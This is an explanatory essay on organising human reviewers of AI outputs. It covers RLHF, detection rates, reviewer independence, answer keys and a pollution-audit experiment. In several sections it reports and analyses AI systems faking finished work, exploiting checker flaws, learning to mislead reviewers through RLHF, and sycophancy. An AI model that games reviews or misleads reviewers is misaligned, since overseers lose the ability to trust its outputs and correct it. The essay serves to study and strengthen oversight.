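# Organising human reviewers of AI outputs: independence, rotation and measured detection

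## How reviewers' verdicts shape an AI system

In human review of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system produces, either to train the system or to decide whether a particular output or action may go ahead. A reviewer is anyone whose rating or approval is used for either purpose, such as a contractor who picks the better of two chatbot answers or an engineer who approves an AI agent's change to a company's code. A defect is a fault that the reviewer ought to catch.

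Reviewers miss defects, and the damage depends on how their verdicts are used. An error at an approval step lets one faulty item through, but errors in verdicts used for training can become part of the system's behaviour and reappear in outputs that nobody checks. Organising reviewers so that others can rely on their verdicts is a fairly new problem in AI, though an old one in pollution auditing and airport screening.

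### From comparisons to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to use people's judgements to shape a language model's behaviour. It starts with a model that only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large base model that completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Developers first train such a model on examples of instructions and good answers so that it responds to requests.

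Next, a reviewer usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use this method rather than asking reviewers to mark every answer because human marks are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. They then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to predict which answer a reviewer would pick.

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B is

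P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the reviewers' choices. If reviewers pick A over B 70% of the time, A's score ends up about 0.85 higher than B's, which is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. Only the difference matters, because adding the same number to both scores would not change the prediction.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No one needs to read these answers. Developers can then collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle.

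Nothing in this chain checks whether an answer is true. Preference data record judgements that people make under time pressure and particular instructions, and a reviewer may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose reviewers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the confident answer higher, and the learning algorithm makes the model more likely to produce it. The scoring doesn't cap that likelihood at 60%, so a modest majority among reviewers can become a near-constant habit in the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also starts from the premise that training can amplify a bias the reward model has learned. It is less clear how much of the amplification comes from the reward model and how much from the learning algorithm. *How RLHF Amplifies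 Sycophancy* (2026), on models' tendency to agree with their users, describes the existing evidence as mostly observational.

### Approval gates

At an approval gate, the system proposes one output or action at a time, and a person allows or blocks it before it takes effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In "real-time oversight", a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. "Systemic oversight" covers many outputs and leads to retraining or redesign.

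When a reviewer's verdict decides whether an output is used, a missed defect does its harm straight away, and good verdicts on other items do not undo it. When verdicts are used for training, one wrong verdict among thousands hardly matters, but a blind spot that many reviewers share matters a great deal. The same verdicts can serve both purposes, because a company that logs its approvals can train the next model on them.

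### Who the reviewers are

Contractors do much of the comparing, and data suppliers recruit them. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Mint, one supplier, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. Dagens PS reported in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that Mercor's network has since passed 100,000 experts. A competitor, Surge AI, supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

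Some OpenAI projects had more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. The pay can be good, though Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes punishing time limits and software surveillance.

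In-house experts more often decide whether an output is accepted, as when an engineer approves a code change or a senior clinician audits diagnoses. Ordinary users are also reviewers when they pick between two answers on a public site such as Chatbot Arena, which developers have used for preference data.

### Three rates and an example team

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance on a given kind of work. The detection rate, d, is the share of defective items that the reviewer rejects or flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects or flags. Prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are defective, describes the work itself.

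Take an invented team of 40 reviewers. Each judges 60 items a day, five days a week, which makes 12,000 items a week. Prevalence is 2%, so 240 of those items are defective. The team's detection rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate 5%. An average week looks like this:

| | Rejected or flagged | Approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective | 168 | 72 | 240 |
| Sound | 588 | 11,172 | 11,760 |
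| Total | 756 | 11,244 | 12,000 |

The team approves 72 defects a week. A manager who looked only at approved items would find more than 99% of them sound, but 98% of all items were sound before review. Each reviewer sees about six defects a week among 300 items. More than three quarters of rejected items are sound, so the people whose work is returned will often have a fair complaint.

### What review error does to training

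The following calculation is the author's own, and its assumptions are deliberately simple. Let an approval earn the system 1 and a rejection 0. A sound output then earns 1 − f on average, because reviewers wrongly reject a share f of sound work. A defective output earns 1 − d, because that is the share that slips past. The reward for being sound rather than defective is the difference:

(1 − f) − (1 − d) = d − f

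For the example team this is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Perfect reviewers would score 1, and reviewers who reject sound and defective work equally often would score 0, however strict they were.

The system may also face a choice between attempting a task honestly and faking it, which here means producing something defective that looks finished. Let an honest attempt succeed with probability s and otherwise earn nothing, because the failure is plain or the system admits it. Honesty then earns s(1 − f) and faking earns 1 − d. Faking pays when

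1 − d > s(1 − f)

With d = 0.70 and f = 0.05, that is any task on which honest attempts succeed less than about 32% of the time. The threshold moves quickly with the detection rate:

| Detection rate (f = 5%) | Reward for being sound, d − f | Faking pays if honest attempts succeed less often than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.45 | 53% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 32% |
| 90% | 0.85 | 11% |
| 99% | 0.94 | 1% |

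The result depends heavily on the assumption that an honest failure earns zero. If reviewers accepted failed honest attempts as often as they accept fakes, honesty would always earn more as long as d exceeded f. The temptation to fake comes from giving no credit to a system that admits it could not do the task.

The quantity d − f already has a name in statistics, Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out its effect on a common form of reinforcement learning in which a checker passes or fails each answer. If p is the share of bad answers, their equation is

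dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Above zero, bad answers die out. At zero the model drifts, and below zero bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues then trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial checking errors and saw the switch at J = 0. Late in training, with f held fixed, the time needed to reach a given low share of bad answers is proportional to 1/J. Halving the example team's 0.65 would double the training time and leave the end point where it was.

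*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds to this reassuring evidence. It includes a training run at the example team's error rates, in which the verifier failed 5% of good programs and passed 30% of bad ones. The model's peak score on unit tests was 0.905, against 0.892 when both error rates were 5%. These are single runs, so the small difference means little, but passing more bad programs did no visible harm.

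Training can tolerate random errors by a checker better than systematic ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one experiment, a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this error, and its true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training.

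A 70% detection rate can describe two different teams. In one, every defect has a 70% chance of being caught. In the other, reviewers always catch seven of ten kinds of defect and never catch the other three. Training will push the system towards those three kinds, because a defective output of that kind earns a reward of 1, slightly more than the 0.95 for a sound one. The studies behind this point mostly used programs or AI judges as checkers rather than people. But people with the same training, rubric and time limit probably miss the same defects, which would put human review closer to the second, worse case.

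### The 2024 experiment and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real reviewers whether training on approval makes defects harder to see. The researchers used two models of about seven billion parameters, small by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and was rewarded using a model of human judgements. The other wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings for the second model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had seen their reviewers check code in much the same way.

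They then recruited 35 reviewers through the freelancing site Upwork for the questions and 10 students for the programs. The reviewers judged 250 questions per dataset, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. After RLHF, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. Their approval rate also rose, by 6 and 14 percentage points respectively, while the correctness of the outputs barely changed.

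On programs that were wrong both before and after training, the student reviewers' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that would raise the threshold for profitable faking from 31% to 50%. The later wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote, whereas the earlier ones typically failed the first. Laziness does not explain the drop, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, wrote slightly more tests, and were paid more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

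Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model saw only the opening of each story. In 86 to 88% of cases that opening did not contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward model saw none of the story. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could teach little except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking (gains in reward without gains in correctness) disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without the human reviewers, though they also found truncated inputs in the programming task.

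The original researchers replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld the story on purpose because real reviewers have no time to check long sources. The second point has some force, because many reviewers are in that position. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when reviewers cannot check the facts, and its numbers are weak evidence about a well-built pipeline. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives other support for the general worry. In that study, RLHF raised the share of top-rated responses to more than 80%, and on a marketplace test it also raised all four kinds of misleading language measured, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

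### Why reviewers miss defects

The example team's 72 missed defects could have four causes, and the count alone does not distinguish them.

Some reviewers miss faults because they lack skill, even when they look carefully. The students in Wen and colleagues' study, for example, tried harder and did worse. Other reviewers don't pay attention, which more expertise would not fix. A contractor quoted by International Business Times Australia admitted to choosing at random without looking at the results, or deliberately picking the worst output.

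A reviewer may also have an interest in approving. Someone who answers to the product team, or whose employer wants the supplier's next contract, can see a defect and still have reasons to let it pass. Other reviewers have no power to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Such a reviewer may spot all 240 defects and stop none of them, and a training course or a shorter shift would not change how many are stopped.

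## Deciding what reviewers must catch

Someone has to decide what counts as a defect before a manager can find out why the example team misses 72 defects a week. The first step is to sort reviewers' judgements. Some have a checkable answer, such as whether a figure in a summary differs from the source, whether a reply breaks a written rule, or whether a command would delete a live database. Others express a preference, such as which of two correct answers has the better tone.

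A judgement is checkable if, when two reviewers disagree, a source, a rule or a test run would show one of them to be wrong. If both could see all the evidence and still reasonably differ, it is a preference. A detection rate requires a count of defects that exist whether or not anyone notices them, so it makes sense only for checkable judgements. For preferences, an organisation can measure consistency (whether a reviewer gives the same verdict twice) and agreement (whether different reviewers give the same verdict).

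Many verdicts mix the two. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one reviewer may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. They recommend asking about narrower qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Some of these will still be matters of taste. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), agreement among human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevancy, clarity and scope. Agreement that low suggests either that the quality is a matter of preference or that the instruction was vague.

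A written rule can turn a preference into something checkable. Reviewers may never agree on whether a medical answer is "too risky", but they can check whether it gives a dose without stating a maximum. Whoever writes the rule settles a question of values for everyone, so the organisation should record who wrote it and why.

### Writing the defect list

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, offer a good starting list. Crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each output: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, beyond a chatbot's proper scope, repetitive, badly formatted, irrelevant, factually wrong, unfaithful to the request or self-contradictory, and whether it refused a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered that score most, while factual errors and unfaithfulness lowered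 it much less. A team that collects only overall scores will therefore learn little about factual errors.

The list has no severity levels, which a team approving actions needs. The example team might use these:

| Severity | Definition | Examples | Reviewer's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Could cause serious harm that nobody can undo | Deleting live customer data; stating a lethal dose as normal | Block it and alert a supervisor |
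| Major | Would mislead the user or spoil the work | Wrong total in a financial summary; invented source | Reject it |
| Minor | Is plainly a fault but has little effect | Wrong date format; repeated paragraph | Flag it for correction |

Each entry on the full list should state what evidence shows that an output has the defect, and give one clear example and one near miss that reviewers should let through. The team also needs a separate detection rate for each severity level. If 168 of its 240 weekly defects are minor, reviewers who caught all of those and none of the others would still have an overall detection rate of 70%.

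Even with a good list, a bad first impression of an answer can affect how reviewers judge it on other questions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed reviewers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Reviewers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt. Checking for specific errors also influenced overall scores, which tracked those errors more closely when reviewers had just checked for them. A team that wants both error checks and overall scores should get them from different people.

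### Building the answer key

An answer key is a set of items for which experts have settled the right verdict. The experts should first judge every item independently, noting the defect, its severity and the evidence. If they talk first, a confident colleague can sway the others, and nobody will know how hard the items were. They should then discuss only the items they disagree on. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), on harms reported in social media posts, followed this order with two annotators. *BAIT* (2026), on bias in news articles, likewise reports agreement from before discussion as a measure of the task's difficulty.

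The experts who write the answer key should not be the reviewers it will be used to score. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a separate team with more expertise labelled 210 randomly chosen items, and the researchers checked their ordinary annotators against those labels. They reported this accuracy separately from the annotators' agreement with one another, which was 81%. Experts can share blind spots too, and if they all miss a defect, the key will list the item as sound. Planting items with known answers avoids this problem.

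Some items will remain in dispute, and how to handle them depends on why the experts disagree. If they lack a fact, a specialist or a test run may supply it. If they read a rule differently, the rule's owner should rewrite it, and the experts should judge the affected items again. If they differ over values, the item belongs with the preferences, along with every expert's verdict. A two-to-one vote should not decide the right answer, because reviewers would then be marked wrong for agreeing with the third expert. The organisation should also publish how many items it removed. If the experts cannot settle 50 items out of 500, the detection rate describes only the other 450, which are probably easier.

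### Why agreement is not accuracy

Building a key is expensive, so it is tempting to report agreement among reviewers instead. The usual measure for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two reviewers give the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned verdicts at random at their own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The guide describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

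Suppose two members of the example team judge the same 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. Each catches 14 defects and wrongly flags 49 sound items, which are the team's usual rates. They catch the same 14 defects, and 40 of their false alarms are the same. Both therefore flag 54 items, each flags another nine alone, and both approve the remaining 928. They agree on 982 items, so p_o is 0.982. Each flags 6.3% of items, so p_e is 0.063² + 0.937², or 0.882. Then

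κ = (0.982 − 0.882) / (1 − 0.882) = 0.85

The two reviewers agree strongly, and both approved the same six defective items. The table compares them with two other pairs that have the same false-alarm rate.

| Pair of reviewers | Detection rate of each | Kappa | Defects caught by at least one, out of 20 | Sound items flagged by at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both miss the same six defects | 70% | 0.85 | 14 | 58 |
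| Both miss all 20 defects | 0% | 0.81 | 0 | 58 |
| Each makes mistakes independently | 70% | 0.14 | about 18 | about 96 |

Kappa hardly changes when the detection rate falls from 70% to zero, because most of the agreement is on items without defects. The independent pair has by far the lowest kappa and catches the most defects, though it also raises more false alarms. A manager who chose reviewers for their agreement would therefore pick a pair that misses more defects.

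Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when defects are rare. In *BAIT*, two annotators agreed on whether one type of bias was present in 45 of 50 articles, but kappa was only 0.23 because one annotator had marked it in just three articles and the other in four. This will happen often at the example team's 2% prevalence, so the team should publish the raw counts beside any kappa.

Hosking and colleagues found a case in which reviewers agreed and were wrong. They told language models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers marked with those that the researchers found themselves.

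| Tone of the answers | Share crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share the researchers marked as factually wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, and crowdworkers noticed the fewest in them. In another experiment in the same paper, the crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa, which the researchers called good. The researchers checked only a subset of the answers and were testing their own hypothesis, but neither could easily explain a tenfold gap. The models date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but people probably still tend to trust a confident tone.

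### Testing whether preferences are stable

Preferences have no answer key, but a team can still check whether its reviewers are consistent by giving them the same item again without telling them it is a repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For the example team, 5% means 15 repeats per reviewer per week. With so few repeats, the result for a reviewer whose true consistency is 80% could easily be off by 20 percentage points in a given week. Four weeks of repeats would halve that margin.

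How consistently people repeat their judgements varies with the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers that did or didn't use their personal details, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original, even with the two answers in reverse order, though one point either way is a generous margin on such a short scale.

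In a harsher test, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) asked 50 people to choose the better of two short AI answers in each of 20 pairs. For four pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One person had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

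This is good evidence that people's stated reasons are a poor check on their choices, but weaker evidence that the choices themselves were arbitrary. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant mentioned it in the written justification, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The other answer was no longer on the screen, and someone may have had a reason for picking one of two similar paragraphs and still forget which one they picked. Ordinary rating work also records the original choice. A repeated-item test comes closer to measuring what a team needs to know.

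Ghafouri and colleagues make the broadest claim, that many ratings reflect no real preference. They cite a person who rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They also report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. The figure applies only to PluriHarms, although the abstract mentions two datasets before giving it.

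The paper's appendix does not support the headline figure. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then simulated majority votes by five people drawn from each half or from everyone. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half flipped the result for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The safer figure is about 11%, which is the effect of dropping the less consistent half of the annotators.

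Even 11% may be a poor guide to ordinary work, because *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily. The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It compares the spread of a person's scores within a topic with the spread across random sets of that person's scores. But the prompts range from benign to harmful by design, so someone who separates a mild prompt from a severe one on the same topic can look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model, but it would make the verdicts stricter, since the consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

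### Disagreement worth keeping

Many researchers would object to filtering out the dissenters at all. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference labels reflect real differences in values, and that developers should keep and release every individual label. Li and colleagues found that education, politics and experience of online abuse all helped predict how harmful a person would find a prompt. The effect was systematic but small, with personal traits alone explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings.

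Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried a format that allows more than one good answer. Malaysia's independence, for instance, can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when the larger federation formed. Twenty Malaysians marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority support. The format is sensible, but this result is close to chance. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts.

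Better evidence comes from training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, majority voting by 0.158, and using only unanimous items by 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of items, so the unanimous version had little data to learn from. A shortage of data is less likely to explain majority voting's result, because averaging also leaves one rating per item and lowered toxicity by 0.229. An AI model scored the toxicity, though it matched human experts 85% of the time.

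How a team should treat a lone dissenter depends on the type of judgement. On a checkable item, the team should go by the evidence, since the dissenter may be the only one who is right. On a matter of preference, the team can give the reviewer the same item again. A reviewer whose verdict changes has given little information. If the verdict stays the same, the reviewer either holds a different view or understands the instruction differently, and the quickest way to find out which is to ask. When a reviewer is consistently harsher than everyone else, the team can correct for that statistically and keep the ratings.

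## Separating reviewers from those who gain from approvals

A reviewer may notice a wrong total in a financial summary but approve it anyway if the person who wants it approved also decides whether the reviewer has work next month. A beneficiary is anyone who gains from an approval, such as a product team that wants to launch, a supplier that sells data, or the author of the work. Beneficiaries rarely need bribes or threats to influence verdicts, because they can do so by choosing or paying the reviewer, assigning the items, seeing or shaping the verdict before it is final, or deciding on the reviewer's renewal and promotion.

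### How a beneficiary influences a verdict

American courts let each side hire its own expert and presume that the expert will be impartial. But forensic experts tend to skew their scores towards the side that retained them, according to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that hired experts come to feel part of a team and unconsciously favour evidence that supports it. Lawyers may also pick experts who already lean their way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that data from real cases cannot show which explanation is right. A company need not settle the question, because it helps in either case to stop people who gain from approvals from choosing the reviewers.

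Payment matters most when it depends on the verdict. Suppose the example team's company pays a data supplier $50 for each accepted item. At the team's usual error rates, a sound item earns the supplier $47.50 on average and a defective one $15. Making an item sound is therefore worth $32.50 to the supplier, the price times d − f. If the supplier's own staff did the checking and caught only 30% of defects, making an item sound would be worth $12.50, and the supplier would have little reason to spend more than that on doing so.

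The people who supply data sometimes also check it. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics questions for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question, and the writer earned nothing if the model solved it too easily. About half of the tasks were reviews of other people's questions, paid at half the advertised $50 an hour. People who review each other's work have a reason to be lenient, although circe's account is second-hand, covers only one person and does not report that anyone approved bad work.

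A product team that controls which items are reviewed, and how often, can undermine even independent reviewers. If the team may resubmit a rejected item unchanged until someone approves it, a defect with a 30% chance of passing each review has a 66% chance of passing within three attempts. The team can also send only its best outputs for review.

Someone who gains from an approval and sees the draft verdict can dispute it before anyone else knows it exists. If they can also edit the record, they may not need to argue, since participants in Wu's experiment seldom objected when shown a choice they had not made. Control over renewal and promotion influences reviewers more slowly, as they notice whose contracts are not renewed.

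| Tie | Remedy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the reviewer | A central office assigns qualified reviewers at random | Some reviewers know the product less well |
| Paying the reviewer | The office pays from a central budget, whatever the verdict | Product teams no longer feel the cost of review and may ask for too much of it |
| Assigning the items | Software draws items from a complete log and records resubmissions | Someone must build the log and a separate queue for urgent items |
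| Seeing or shaping the verdict | The reviewer submits a locked verdict, which the beneficiary can then appeal | Simple misunderstandings take longer to clear up |
| Deciding on renewal or promotion | The office decides, using detection and false-alarm rates | Measurement takes time, and the office sees less of the reviewer's daily work |

Suppose the example team judges work from product teams and from the data supplier, and the company also trains its model on ratings that users give to answers to their own questions. The remedies then look like this:

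| Beneficiary | Present tie | Change | What the company gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product team | Picks its reviewers, comments on draft verdicts and writes their appraisals | The central office takes over all three tasks; the team may supply facts and appeal | Quick informal answers, and some knowledge of the product |
| Data supplier that earns money per accepted item | Employs the people who approve its items | The company's reviewers decide on acceptance without seeing the supplier's name | The cost of repeating the supplier's check |
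| User who rates an answer to their own question | Is both reviewer and beneficiary, and may reward flattery | The company treats the rating as a preference and asks someone else to check facts and flattery in a sample | Some of the user's privacy, and context that only the user has |

Human review reduces users' privacy. International Business Times Australia describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read users' real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes containing personal details, and score the replies for faults such as sycophancy.

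### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best test of such remedies comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit, with a private auditor visiting three times a year to measure emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The rules limited audit teams to 15 plants a year and audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

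The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, whom the plant had to use.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days later. These second examinations are back-checks.
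- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 81%, to about 5%. Some fabrication probably continued, because auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

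Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The gap shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped, so a few very dirty plants account for part of it. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were only slightly above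 it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together because they had too few plants to test each one alone, so the evidence on their separate effects is only suggestive. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before the bonus began, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. No evidence isolates the effects of random assignment or central payment, the two parts that most directly separate auditors from plants.

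The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks do little if a plant can still hire an auditor known to be lenient, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the work. More checking may not be enough either. Their companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly.

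### What carries over to AI review

Random assignment and central payment should be easier to arrange for AI outputs than for factories, because software can send an item to any reviewer. Back-checks should also be more accurate, because a stored answer stays the same while a plant's emissions can change between visits. But back-checks are still expensive, since repeating 20% of the example team's work means 2,400 items a week, the full workload of eight reviewers. An accuracy bonus makes sense only for checkable judgements, since on matters of taste it would reward reviewers for imitating the back-checker.

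Reviewers, too, have to be paid enough to do honest work. A freelancer quoted by Bianet said that a client had sharply cut the time allowed per task and that workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. A reviewer in that position has to either rush the work or lose money, much like an auditor who receives 24,000 rupees for a 40,000-rupee job.

About 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants under the old system may have been the most likely not to file one. The equivalent in AI is an output that never enters the review queue, so the items for review should come from a complete log.

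The main difference is that Gujarat's auditors could have found the truth by taking a measurement, and the new system gave them a reason to take it and report the result. A reviewer who cannot see a subtle bug will miss it no matter who pays them. Suppose the example team's reviewers noticed 20 of their 72 missed defects and approved them under pressure. Perfect separation would then raise the detection rate from 70% to 78%, and the other 52 defects would need a different remedy. Audits of factories' working conditions, where the supplier often pays, are a useful second comparison and closer to ordinary inspection work.

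Honest verdicts must also have consequences. The plants cleaned up where they feared punishment, but a product team that can launch despite a rejection has little reason to fear one. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

### Judging alone

Reviewers who gain nothing from approvals may still influence each other. For example, a reviewer on the central payroll may copy a colleague. Judging alone, which means giving a verdict without seeing a colleague's verdict or the author's name, prevents this, but a reviewer who judges alone may still work for the product team. Judging alone matters most when two people review the same item, because the company pays for a second judgement and doesn't get one if the second reviewer simply goes along with the first.

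An AI system's suggestion can have the same effect as a colleague's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some first saw labels suggested by a language model, and their own labels moved strongly towards the suggestions. They felt more confident but worked no faster, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions compared with 54 without them. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the added time.

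The model scored higher against these labels than against labels from people who had worked unaided. A team that shows reviewers an AI system's draft verdicts and then uses the reviewers' verdicts as the answer key will therefore overrate the system. The themes were partly a matter of interpretation, so the suggestions may influence reviewers less on items with checkable answers. A simple precaution is to have reviewers submit their own verdict before they see the suggestion, and to keep both versions if they change their minds.

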